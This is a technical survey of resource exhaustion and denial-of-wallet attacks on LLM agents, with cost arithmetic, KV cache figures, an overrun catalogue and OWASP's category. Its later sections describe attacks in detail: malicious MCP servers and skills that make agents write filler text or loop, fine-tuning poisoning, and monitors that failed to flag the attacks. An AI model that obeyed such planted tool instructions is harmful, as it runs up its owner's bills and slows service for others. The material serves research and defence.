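# Resource Exhaustion and Unbounded Memory in LLM Agents under Adversarial Input

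## How an agent's state grows and who pays for it

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. The model can output a request for an action, such as opening a web page or running a command, then take in the result and output the next step. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the actions (tool calls) and stores the results. Coding assistants, research assistants and many office assistants work this way.

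Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, including web pages, documents, program output, and replies from other companies' services. The harness keeps this text because later steps may depend on it, and the model rereads it at every step, which uses memory and money. Someone who can get an agent to read their text may therefore be able to run up its owner's bill, fill the memory of the server it runs on, or push its instructions out of the context window. Security researchers call this resource exhaustion. The obvious remedy is to set limits in advance on how much an agent may store and spend, but the agent then sometimes has to forget things it needs or stop before it has finished.

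Models read and write text in tokens, units of about a word or part of a word, and providers usually bill by the token.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent why a test fails. The harness builds a first input from the agent's standing instructions, a description of each available tool, and the developer's question, and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to read a file. The harness reads the file, appends the request and the file's contents to the input, and sends the whole input again. The model then returns a request to run the test. The harness runs it, appends the error output, and sends everything a third time. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness shows that reply to the developer.

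*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) finds the same loop in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents.

Some providers offer to store the conversation so that the harness can send only what is new instead of resending everything. OpenAI has this option, but Codex leaves it off, partly to serve customers who do not allow OpenAI to retain their data. The option mainly saves network traffic. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Persistent Billable State* that earlier tool results can enter the next billed input whether the harness or the provider keeps the history.

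The number of calls is not fixed in advance. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool request, which depends on the input the model has just received.

### Where the state sits

An agent's state is spread over its context, the KV cache and persistent memory, and a different party pays for each.

The context is the input to the current model call, including the tool-call history (the record of past tool calls and their results). The user's messages, the model's replies and every tool's results add to it. It can grow only as large as the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call, and Bolin notes that the window must hold the output as well. When the context nears this limit, the harness must shorten the history, usually by having a model summarise it (compaction). Many harnesses also keep the full transcript on disk, where the window does not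 limit it, but the model no longer sees what the summary left out. Whoever holds the account with the model's provider pays for every token of context at each call.

The KV cache is GPU memory where the server stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token of an active request. Storing them saves the server from recomputing them for each new word of the reply. The server builds the cache only from the context, so anyone who can lengthen the context can enlarge the cache. The cache can grow until it fills the GPUs' memory, which their operator pays for. If several customers share the GPUs, they may have to wait longer, because a server whose memory is full has to interrupt a request.

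Persistent memory consists of notes, files or database entries that outlast a task or session. The agent writes to it by calling a tool, the harness may also write to it, and what they store often began as outside text. Disk space limits its size, as does a database quota if the operator has set one. The storage itself costs little. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the document database that a research agent builds in one session and found a median of 7.4 MB, with larger sessions above 49 MB. The expense comes when the harness loads a stored item into the context, where it costs as much as any other text. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives context and persistent memory separate capacities in its formal model of agent costs, and a stored item can take part in a model call only after the harness has loaded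 it.

Losing the KV cache does no lasting harm because the server can rebuild it from the text, though this takes time and computation. Chang and colleagues contrast this with losing files or database entries, which can cause the task to fail.

Running tools also takes memory and money that token counts don't include. In the same measurements, the isolated environment in which a coding agent compiles and tests programs reached 28 GB of ordinary memory. For one automated-research agent, such environments made up over 99% of the estimated cost of a request. For most agents that mainly read and write text, though, it makes sense to look at token use first.

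### The arithmetic of rereading

Let *s* be the number of tokens that every call carries from the start: instructions, tool descriptions and the user's question. Let *d* be the number that each call adds, counting both the model's reply and the tool result. The first call then sends *s* tokens, the second *s* + *d*, the third *s* + 2*d*, and call number *k* sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *n* calls the total input is

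*ns* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

With *s* = 4,000, *d* = 2,000 and *n* = 50, the last call sends 102,000 tokens, the largest context of the run. The run sends 2.65 million tokens in total, of which 200,000 are fifty copies of the opening material and 2.45 million are history. If the run lasts 100 calls instead, the final context about doubles, to 202,000 tokens, while the total rises to 10.3 million, nearly four times as much. Zhang and colleagues use the same formula with the average length of a tool result in place of *d*.

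A single long tool result has the same effect on a smaller scale. If it arrives after call *i* of *n*, it is included in the input of all *n* − *i* later calls. In a run of fifty calls, a 20,000-token web page that arrives after the fifth call adds 900,000 tokens, which increases the run's total by about a third. If the same page arrives after call 45, it adds 100,000 tokens.

The context window caps the number of tokens in a single call, and so the cost of that call, but the total cost still rises with every call. Windows are also large now. Tirmazi and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, has a window of a million tokens and a price of $10 per million input tokens, so one full call costs $10 before any discount. Even a very generous discount on old text would leave the total unbounded. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*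 (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out a tariff under which the price of a retained token falls by a constant factor each round. This limits the lifetime charge for any one token, but the charge for the session still has no ceiling because new tokens keep arriving.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations by agents in realistic work settings, reports median model calls and median input tokens for several conditions, which allows a rough check of the formula. The medians were 18 calls and 255,000 tokens for runs without what the benchmark calls persistence, and 40 calls and 934,000 tokens for runs with it. Fitting the formula to these figures gives *s* ≈ 7,100 and *d* ≈ 835. With those values, it predicts 427,000 tokens for an intermediate condition with 25 calls and 213,000 for a set of tasks with 16 calls; the measured medians were 414,000 and 207,000. The median calls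 and median tokens may come from different runs, so the close match is partly luck, but the curve has the right shape.

Coding agents add more per call. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers and found that steps that lengthened the context added about 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average, close to the 2,000 assumed above. Fifty calls is a long session in that collection, but some sessions are much longer. *TokTier* (2026), a study of tokenization, reports similar context sizes in other coding traces. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analysed a Microsoft research agent used by businesses, whose context starts smaller and grows quickly.

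| Source | Model calls | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, coding sessions | 15 tool-triggered calls per session at the median, 1,107 at the 99th percentile | Cached history per call: median 126,000 (Claude Code) and 116,000 (Codex); 99th percentile 918,000 and 231,000 |
| *TokTier*, coding agents | 3–5 per user message at the median, 87–103 at the 99th percentile | Median context 86,000 (Codex) to 123,000 (Claude Code) |
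| Arya and colleagues, research agent | 13 per session at the median, 160 at the 99th percentile | Median context 9,800 at call 1, 41,000 at call 11, 68,000 at call 30 |
| *Unfinished-Bench*, with persistence | 40 per run at the median | 934,000 input tokens over the whole run |

The formula assumes that the history only grows, which is often false over a long session. In the Microsoft data, nine in ten sessions with more than one call contained at least one call with less context than the one before. The logs do not record why; the harness may have summarised or cut the history, or passed a subtask to a different model. Each drop restarts the sum from a lower base.

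### What prompt caching changes

Because the harness only appends, each input normally begins with the entire previous input. A server that has kept the KV cache from the earlier call can reuse it and process only the new tokens. This is called prompt caching or prefix caching, and providers pass on part of the saving to customers.

Zhu and colleagues list the prices for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to 4.8 models as $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $6.25 per million written to the cache and $0.50 per million read from it. At those prices, the input for the fifty-call run costs $13.25 without caching. With perfect caching, it costs $0.64 to write 102,000 tokens once and $1.27 to read back 2.55 million, or $1.91 in total. A run of 100 calls with perfect caching costs $6.31, more than three times as much for twice the calls, because the quadratic part of the cost is ten times smaller but still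 grows quadratically.

Bolin writes that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear rather than quadratic, which is true of the number of tokens the server processes afresh but not of the number it reads. Each new token of a reply still draws on the stored keys and values of the history before it, and providers charge for those reads. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, but cache reads still made up 59.5% of the estimated cost, compared with 11.2% for the models' output.

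The saving also depends on a cache hit, and a miss is slow. Lu and colleagues timed a model on a laptop GPU with a history of 65,536 tokens. A request took 48.1 seconds when the server had to process the history from scratch and 0.21 seconds when it could reuse the cache, and the cost differed by a factor of 237. Because the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and the card had 4 GB of memory, the exact ratio should not carry over to a data centre.

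A cache hit requires an exact match from the first token onwards. Chang and colleagues measured hit rates of up to 99% for Claude Code, which mostly appends to its context, and 1% or lower for a research agent that rearranged its context at each step. Providers also clear the cache after a while, so the next call must come before then. Zhu and colleagues found a hit rate of 97.5% when a tool result triggered the call and 84.4% when a human did, since people stop to read and think. The next call must also reach a machine that holds the cache. For Microsoft's research agent, average reuse was 88.9% when consecutive calls stayed on the same deployment of a model and 29.0% when the second went to another deployment in the same region.

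Many agents connect to third-party tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and an MCP server may announce a changed list of tools mid-conversation. Tool descriptions appear near the beginning of the input, so a harness that accepts the change loses the cache match for nearly everything after them. In the fifty-call example, a complete miss on the last call raises its input cost from about 6 cents to about 64. Bolin mentions such misses as an engineering nuisance, but a hostile tool could cause them deliberately without adding much text.

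With caching, the history still takes up just as much of the context window, and the server now has reason to hold the history's keys and values between calls as well as during them. *TokTier* points out that even the work of converting text into tokens can grow quadratically if the server converts the entire history again at each call.

### How much GPU memory a token takes

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each layer contains several attention heads that look back over earlier tokens. For every token, each layer stores one key vector and one value vector per KV head. The memory for one token is therefore

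2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per element,

where the 2 stands for the key and the value. A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per element needs 327,680 bytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB. A million tokens would take 328 GB.

These dimensions belong to Llama-2-70B, whose design is public. Arya and colleagues use it as a stand-in because Microsoft does not disclose the models it runs, so their memory figures are estimates based on measured token counts. They estimate that the research agent's median session needs 25.7 GiB at its peak (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB) and that a session at the 99th percentile needs 81.6 GiB. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB, and the model's weights need room as well. Operators usually spread a model of this size over several GPUs, which lets such a session fit,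 but it still takes up the same amount of memory in total.

KV cache size per token varies widely between models. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives 128 KiB for Llama-3.1-8B, 256 KiB for Qwen3-32B and 504 KiB for Llama-3.1-405B. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger than Qwen3-32B but needs only about 69 KiB, because its multi-head latent attention stores a compressed vector that keys and values share. At that rate, 100,000 tokens take 7 GB instead of 33 GB. The cache still grows with every token, so long sessions can need a lot of memory. Chang and colleagues found up to 11 GB of KV cache for one Claude Code session running on DeepSeek-V4.

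Some attention layers keep a state of fixed size however long the text is. Shi and colleagues compare one of these, KDA from the Kimi Linear model, with other designs, but only as a single building block, not as a complete model. No input could enlarge the cache of a model made only of such layers, but the model would have to fit a million tokens of history into the same space as a thousand. Designs that keep a separate entry for each token avoid this compression, but their memory use grows with the input.

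### What the attacker controls

The attacker is an outsider who controls some of what the agent reads, such as a web page, a document, a tool result or an error message, or who runs a third-party tool that the agent's owner has connected. The attacker does not control the model, the harness or the harness's record of resource use.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose a defence against roughly this attacker, but assume the attacker can also alter database records and intermediate results. They also assume that the harness can count the tokens in a request before sending it and that the provider enforces a maximum reply length. Any guarantee about total spending depends heavily on those two assumptions. Zhang and colleagues consider a more limited attacker, who controls only what one remote tool returns after the owner has allowed the agent to use it. This attacker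 has no passwords, cannot access the owner's files or network, and cannot see the agent's hidden instructions.

We assume here that the user and the provider are honest. This excludes customers who flood a shared server with their own requests, and thieves with a stolen account key, who can run up a bill without using an agent.

Even an attacker this restricted has some influence over every term of the formula. Long tool results raise *d*. Results that suggest another check, or report an error that seems worth a retry, raise *n*. An attacker can also partly influence *s*, because the developer of a third-party tool may write the description that the harness sends with every call. A thousand extra tokens in that description add 50,000 tokens over fifty calls. The harm is usually stated as an amplification factor, which is the resources a task uses under attack divided by those it uses without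 one.

An attack can look like ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues note that a tool result can drive up the cost while having the right format, staying on topic and breaking no content rule. Chen and colleagues count an attack as successful if the agent completes its work but uses far more tokens than the work required. An attack is called denial of wallet when the service keeps running but the owner pays far more for it.

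## What counts as resource exhaustion

An agent exhausts a resource when it uses so much that too little remains for the work its owner intended. The resource can be GPU memory, room in the context window, disk space, computing time or money. The term can also be used more loosely to include gross overspending that the owner can still afford, a sense that better suits denial of wallet.

Denial of service means that people entitled to a service cannot get it in time or at all. A server with full GPU memory denies service to the customers waiting in its queue.

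Livelock is constant activity without progress, as when an agent keeps calling a tool that can never succeed. Because the agent's history keeps growing, each useless call tends to cost more than the last. The user never gets an answer, and the owner pays for every attempt. Livelock is hard to recognise as it happens, because an agent that checks every minute on a slow build leaves nearly the same record as one that checks on a build that crashed an hour ago.

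### Two ratios

The amplification factor compares the resources that one task uses with and without an attack. The attacker's advantage compares two parties:

attacker's advantage = extra cost to the victim ÷ cost to the attacker.

The amplification factor depends on which resource is measured. The fifty-call run in the previous section sent 2.65 million input tokens, which cost $1.91 with perfect caching. Three kinds of interference would change those totals as follows.

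| Interference | Factor in input tokens | Factor in input cost, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| A 20,000-token page arrives after call 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The run lasts 100 calls instead of 50 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| The last call misses the cache completely | 1.0 | 1.3 |

The cache miss adds no tokens, so an owner who watches only the token count would overlook a 30% rise in the input bill. The cost of the original task matters too. Doubling the cost of a $40 job adds about twenty times as much to the owner's bill as raising the cost of a question from 2 cents to $2, even though the question's cost rises by a factor of 100.

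Suppose an attacker spends $1 to publish the 20,000-token page. Reading it adds about 57 cents to the cost of one agent's run, so the attacker has spent more than the victim. If a thousand agents read the page during similar runs, their owners together lose about $565, and the attacker's advantage is 565, although the amplification factor for each run is still 1.3.

An owner needs the amplification factor to decide how much credit to keep in reserve. The attacker's advantage helps show whether an attack is worth the money, although an attacker with a grudge may accept a poor ratio.

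### Gligor's maximum waiting time

In 1984 the computer security researcher Virgil Gligor defined denial of service in operating systems in terms of a maximum waiting time. A service has a stated limit on how long an authorised user should have to wait for it, and some users deny the service to others if they make the others wait longer than this limit.

This definition does not depend on motive and covers a service that is too slow as well as one that is down. But it needs a value for *T*, which is hard to set for an agent because nobody fixes the number of model calls in advance.

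Even with a good value for *T*, the definition misses an agent that finishes on time at hundreds of times the normal cost. Suppose *T* is ten minutes, and a task that normally costs 20 cents finishes in five minutes but costs $60, which is 300 times as much. Gligor's condition is not met, because *W* is less than *T*.

The $60 task counts as denial of service under Gligor's definition if it makes later users wait, but that happens only when the owner has a fixed budget. With a budget of $100 a month, the task leaves enough for 200 normal tasks instead of 500. Once the money runs out, the next user has to wait until the following month, which is much longer than ten minutes. An owner with no spending limit would keep paying, and nobody would have to wait.

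A better fix is to add a maximum cost *C*, so that the service meets its terms only if it delivers within time *T* and for no more than *C*. Denial of wallet then means that an attacker pushes the cost above *C*, whether or not the answer arrives in time. Someone still has to choose a *C* that suits the task.

### Five cases

A retry loop can exhaust a budget without any attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes a Claude Code user who spent $235 in four days because of a loop involving compaction. The definition of exhaustion should not require intent, because the money is gone whether or not anyone intended the loss. Intent matters for deciding whether there was an attack. The attacker's advantage is undefined without an attacker, but one can still calculate an amplification factor by comparing the run with one that lacks the fault.

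The $60 answer harms the account holder, who has to pay for it. If the answer is correct and on time, the user loses nothing and may never see the bill. Checking the answer's quality would not reveal the problem. This is denial of wallet if hostile text drove up the cost, but an inefficient agent can run up the same bill without an attack.

Some users want a very long job, such as a review of every file in a large codebase. It may use as many tokens as an attacked run, but the user asked for the work and the owner agreed to pay, so neither is harmed. Amplification should be measured against the same job without interference, which gives this job a factor of 1. The typical job would be a poor baseline because ordinary use varies so much. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the 99th percentile had 74 times as many tool-triggered calls as the median. An honest user's long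 job can still deny service to others if it fills a shared server and makes them wait past the maximum.

A poisoned memory entry can do harm without exhausting resources. Suppose an attacker replaces a correct payment address in the agent's persistent memory with a false one of the same length. The memory is now less accurate and the owner may lose money, but the agent uses no more tokens or storage than before, so this is not resource exhaustion. The attack would count as resource exhaustion if the false entry made the agent repeat its checks in every later session, or if it were long enough to push useful notes out of a full memory.

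A spending cap can shift the harm from the agent's owner to its users. With a cap of $1 per task, an attacker cannot make the owner pay more than $1, but the agent may stop before the user has an answer, which turns denial of wallet into denial of service. If a whole team shares a monthly cap, one attacked task could leave everyone without the agent until the next month. A cap can also stop an honest user's long job. When Khan tested a budget library with a cap of about half a cent, the library stayed within the cap by refusing to make the call, which Khan labels "refusal-to-operate".

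### Overruns outside the laboratory

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 agent frameworks (software for building or running agents) between 2023 and April 2026. Khan chose agent projects from GitHub, where developers publish code and users report bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget or token limit or had a bug report about runaway costs.

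Khan then searched the projects' reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates in the final survey, Khan kept 110. In 63 of these, a user reported an overrun with reproducible symptoms. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a limit was missing or broken. Of the rest, 14 were requests for a budget feature and 5 were borderline.

The worst loss, reported by one user, was about $2,150 and dominates the catalogue's total. Other entries give token counts instead of dollar amounts. In one framework, a model that monitored the agent's work took in up to 2 million tokens in a single call. In another incident, one image encoded as text caused a 31-fold context overflow. Some of this growth was deliberate. A maintainer of the smolagents framework explained that the team chose not to truncate steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors".

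Developers often fixed the bugs within a day or two of a report, but by then at least one user had paid for the overrun. Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before it cost a user money. This is only weak evidence that prevention fails, because people seldom report overruns that never happened.

A second person classified the reports without seeing Khan's labels. Khan measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.837 for a scheme with four classes: fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. This is strong agreement, but it does not directly support the count of 63 confirmed incidents, because that count comes from a different grouping. In the four-class scheme, 82 of the 110 entries have one of the two bug labels.

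The raters agreed much less on causes, with a kappa of only 0.44. Khan's scheme, described as exploratory, sorts the entries into eight mechanisms. Retry loops were the most common with 27 entries, followed by failures to track or show costs with 22. Context growth and storage growth had 13 each. The raters agreed fairly well on which entries involved cost tracking or images and other media, but the remaining categories overlap. These counts therefore don't establish that retry loops are the leading cause of overruns.

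Khan chose projects partly because they had overruns, so the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. It also leaves out closed products such as Cursor and Replit Agent, as well as incidents that companies recorded only internally. Nobody knows how many times agents ran in the same period, so the 63 cannot be converted into a rate. Entries rose from 25 in 2024 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects and users grew too.

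Khan tried to reduce the selection problem with a second sample of 20 popular agent projects, chosen without searching for cost problems. These projects had 3,461 reports, and the 186 that were read included qualifying cases from 12 projects, or 60% (95% confidence interval 40% to 77%). This makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original 21 frameworks. However, only one person labelled this sample, and many labels are based on a title and first comment. The 60% is also a share of projects, so it is weak evidence of the share of runs that go wrong.

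The incidents that Khan describes in detail resulted from software faults and missing limits. They show that deployed agents can run up large costs through mechanisms an attacker might exploit, but not how often attackers exploit them.

### OWASP's category

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes applications that let users make a model do "excessive and uncontrolled" work. OWASP previously called this category Denial of Service and widened it in 2025 to include denial of wallet, according to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*.

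The category is broader than resource exhaustion in that it includes model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The owner may have been paid for every query and had capacity to spare, but still loses control of a valuable model.

OWASP's 2025 entry fits attacks on agents less well. In its examples, the attacker sends the requests, and one recommended defence is to limit requests from each source. If a hostile web page makes an agent make 100 calls, the application may have received only one request, from an honest user. That limit would not stop the run, though OWASP also recommends limiting the total number of actions.

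OWASP's references for the entry include a real incident at the software company Sourcegraph, which the list describes as API limits manipulation and a denial-of-service attack. The incident shows that attackers target the capacity of such services, but it is not an example of exhaustion through hostile tool results or web pages. An attacker who can change a service's limits has more power than one who only supplies text for an agent to read.

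The 2026 edition addresses agents more directly. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, the edition emphasises that attackers can cause expensive computation "at negligible cost to themselves", which is a large attacker's advantage. It names tools connected through MCP as one way to multiply the cost of an input, and recommends spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. It classifies instructions planted in persistent memory as prompt injection, the use of input text to change a model's behaviour. This is consistent with not counting the false payment address as resource exhaustion.

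Unbounded Consumption was tenth in the 2025 list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it rose to sixth in 2026 and includes a chart of the changes credited to OWASP. Invicti also puts it sixth, as does the order of risks in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, but Cyber Security News published a list that leaves it tenth. Sixth place has better support, though OWASP's announcement of the new edition (2026) mentions updated rankings without giving this category's position.

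According to Invicti, practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the score and incident data one-quarter, so the rise does not necessarily mean that attacks became more frequent. The incident data came from 7,714 public records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributed the category's rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with it.

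## Attacks that make an agent run longer

Providers let the harness set a maximum length for each reply. If that maximum is *M* tokens, an attack on a single reply can make the owner pay for at most *M* tokens of output. But an agent's run contains many replies, and *n* replies can total up to *nM* tokens without any one of them exceeding the limit. With *M* = 16,384 and *n* = 6, the run can produce 98,304 tokens.

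Each call includes the earlier replies as input, so replies of maximum length also add 15 × 16,384 ≈ 246,000 input tokens by the sixth call. A limit on reply length bounds the total input and output tokens only if something also limits the number of calls, *n*.

### Attacks on a single reply

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes four earlier attacks that cannot get past *M*. One of them, Engorgio, optimises a prompt so that the model keeps writing instead of ending its reply, and it requires access to the model's internals. Another, AutoDoS, gets long replies from models that the attacker can only query. A third, OverThink, hides decoy problems in documents that the model retrieves, which lengthens its reasoning but leaves the final answer correct.

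The fourth attack, P-DoS, tampers with a model's training, so an attacker who can only supply a web page or a tool result cannot use it. Asking a model to repeat a word forever has limited effect, because the length of the examples used in fine-tuning (a later round of training) limits the length of its replies. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) added one malicious example to the fine-tuning data for OpenAI's GPT-4o. This cost less than $1 and lengthened the model's replies from about 500 tokens to the 16,000-token limit.

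Except for OverThink, these attacks tend to produce long text unrelated to the task, which a user is likely to notice.

*Breaking Agents* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2024; peer-reviewed version 2025) describes attacks on an agent's loop rather than its reply. The attacks mislead agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, including in systems where several agents work together, and so induce a form of livelock. According to Zhou and colleagues, such loops often make the task fail, so the user at least learns that something is wrong.

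### A tool that delays its result

Zhou and colleagues designed an attack in which the task still succeeds. The attacker runs an MCP server with a useful tool, which the agent has a legitimate reason to call. Instead of the result, the server returns a notice that one stage is complete and requests another call. The model must write out a long filler text in each call, and if it shortens the text, the server requests a retry. After a set number of stages, the server returns the tool's unaltered result and the agent answers the user's question. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to adjust the server's wording. The attacker doesn't modify the model, the harness or the user's request.

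The experiments used six models and two collections of tool-use questions, ToolBench (261 questions, 105 servers) and BFCL (203 questions, 80 servers). Each question needed only one tool. Replies had a limit of 16,384 tokens, and the agents ran in a simulator with canned tool results.

| Model | ToolBench: output tokens | ToolBench: success | BFCL: output tokens | BFCL: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
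| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 → 81,830 (315×) | 98.1% → 96.2% | 195 → 77,052 (395×) | 100% → 93.9% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 → 65,273 (102×) | 94.6% → 80.5% | 770 → 67,585 (88×) | 98.5% → 82.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 (100×) | 95.0% → 83.1% | 389 → 67,656 (174×) | 88.8% → 83.3% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 (483×) | 90.8% → 81.2% | 87 → 57,255 (658×) | 83.8% → 78.2% |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 → 65,546 (333×) | 86.6% → 78.9% | 157 → 68,464 (436×) | 95.4% → 76.3% |
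| Seed-32B | 1,298 → 85,037 (66×) | 90.4% → 84.3% | 950 → 90,298 (95×) | 98.0% → 92.4% |

The success figures fall by 2 to 19 percentage points, so "near normal" describes Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench much better than Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. Some of the drop may not reflect wrong answers, because Zhou and colleagues counted an attacked question as a success only if the agent both went through the long sequence and answered correctly. A correct answer reached without that sequence therefore lowered the success figure.

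The factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, where it normally writes only 87 tokens. Under attack it writes 57,255, the smallest attacked total in the table. Seed-32B produced the largest total, 90,298 tokens, but its factor is 95 because it normally writes 950. Attacked totals differ by a factor of 1.6 across the table and normal totals by a factor of 15, so the amplification factor depends mostly on how many tokens the model writes without the attack.

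*Beyond Max Tokens* presents its 658-fold increase as an increase in cost per query, but the figure counts only output tokens. Suppose input costs $2 per million tokens and output $10, with no caching, and every call includes 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. A normal run needs two model calls and costs about 0.9 cents. An attacked run with six tool calls, a final answer and 57,255 output tokens costs about $1.00, or 110 times as much. If each call starts with 10,000 tokens instead, roughly what Microsoft's research agent sends in its first call, the factor falls to about 27. The owner's extra cost is around a dollar in both cases.

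The attack works without the automated search. A version Zhou and colleagues wrote by hand averaged between 33,000 and 71,000 output tokens. The search mainly made the attack more reliable. With Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, it raised the share of questions where the attack worked and the answer was correct from 51.3% to 80.5%. OverThink, which the experimenters placed in the user's question, never averaged more than about 13,000 tokens, as expected from the single-reply limit.

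The attack can also slow service for other customers of the same server. It raised peak KV cache use from typically below 1% to between 35% and 74%, and an ordinary workload on the same machines ran 35% to 66% slower.

### What the monitors looked for

Zhou and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the original servers' tool descriptions, which was between 39 and 94 depending on the scoring model. The attack's text was repetitive and easy to predict, so it scored only between 11 and 15 and the filter did not block it.

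They also asked the model itself whether to abort suspicious behaviour, and gave the full record of each run to two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3. All three monitors flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, but often flagged OverThink. This is a weak test of detection in general, because these safety models are designed to detect harmful content and the attack contains none. Capping tokens and tool calls limited the attack's resource use, but it still used most of what the caps allowed.

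Counting output tokens would probably have worked in this benchmark, where normal answers averaged at most 1,298 tokens. It would be much less reliable in ordinary use, where legitimate sessions vary far more in length.

### Loops across several tools

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, used much simpler tools. They added 14 tools from three malicious servers to an agent's tool list. Some require repeated verification. Others lead the agent through stages of review and then send it back to the first stage, or add side tasks the user never requested. Any single call can look like reasonable care, so the waste is visible only over the whole run. The paper attributes the loops to the composition of the tool list, but the attacker still writes text telling the agent which tool to call next.

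In one experiment, a general-purpose agent had 100 ordinary tools along with the 14 malicious ones, and its total token use rose by up to 14.6 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models kept nearly their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. On HumanEval, a programming test, three models dropped below 10% accuracy, which makes the attack a denial of service as well as a denial of wallet. The agent either ran out of budget before finishing its checks or spoiled a correct solution by revising it.

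The second experiment used Qwen-Code, a coding agent in real use, with 44 ordinary tools and seven programming problems that every model could solve without the added tools. Average token use rose by a factor of 5.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 101 for GLM-4.6 and 142 for MiniMax-M2. Despite its smaller increase, GLM-4.6 used far more tokens than MiniMax-M2, 33.8 million per problem compared with 6.5 million. Some runs exhausted their budgets without producing an answer. Sessions allowed up to 1,000 turns with 20 tool calls per turn, far more than Zhou and colleagues' server used.

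These factors count input and output together, so they include the quadratic growth from rereading and aren't directly comparable with the 658. Seven problems is also a very small sample. The malicious tools made up almost a quarter of the Qwen-Code list, and an owner who vets new servers might not approve three malicious ones.

Ordinary tools can make the problem worse. On HumanEval, GLM-4.7 used 7.6 times its normal tokens with only the malicious tools present, and 14.6 times when the 100 ordinary tools were also present. Lee and colleagues suggest that ordinary calls break up the repetition and make the loop harder to recognise, but they did not test this explanation. When they applied NoWait, which shortens the model's reasoning at each step, amplification still reached 15.4 times because shortening each step does not reduce the number of steps.

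### An installed skill

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that users can extend with skills, which are packages of written instructions and small programs. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put the delayed-result method into a skill and installed it in a full copy of OpenClaw. They tested it at three strengths, from a short filler text over two stages to 2,000 filler items over five stages.

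| Model | Input tokens, normal → strongest attack | Output tokens | Estimated cost | Expected result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 (16.4×) | 267 → 1,273 | $0.019 → $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 (2.9×) | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 (5.1×) | 343 → 5,333 | $0.187 → $1.011 | No |

The output figures are tiny compared with those in *Beyond Max Tokens*. OpenClaw gives the model a command line, and Gemini and DeepSeek used it to write short scripts that produced the filler instead of writing it out token by token. Gemini wrote some of the filler itself before switching to scripts. DeepSeek switched early, and its input hardly changed between the weakest setting and the strongest. When Dong and colleagues changed part of the filler at every stage to make scripting harder, DeepSeek read the change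 and updated its script.

Even with scripting, each extra call used input tokens for OpenClaw's instructions, the descriptions of all enabled skills (used or not), and the growing history. Normal runs already used many tokens for the same reason, which helps explain why these factors are so much lower than the simulator's.

The estimated costs are upper bounds because they ignore the discount for cached text. About 91% of Gemini's attacked input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked run costs about 6 cents instead of 29, and the attack multiplies the cost by 11 instead of 14.8. The measured increase also depends on the baseline. Dong and colleagues compared median use under attack with median use for normal requests. In one matched pair of Gemini runs, the attacked run used 8.9 times as many tokens as the normal one.

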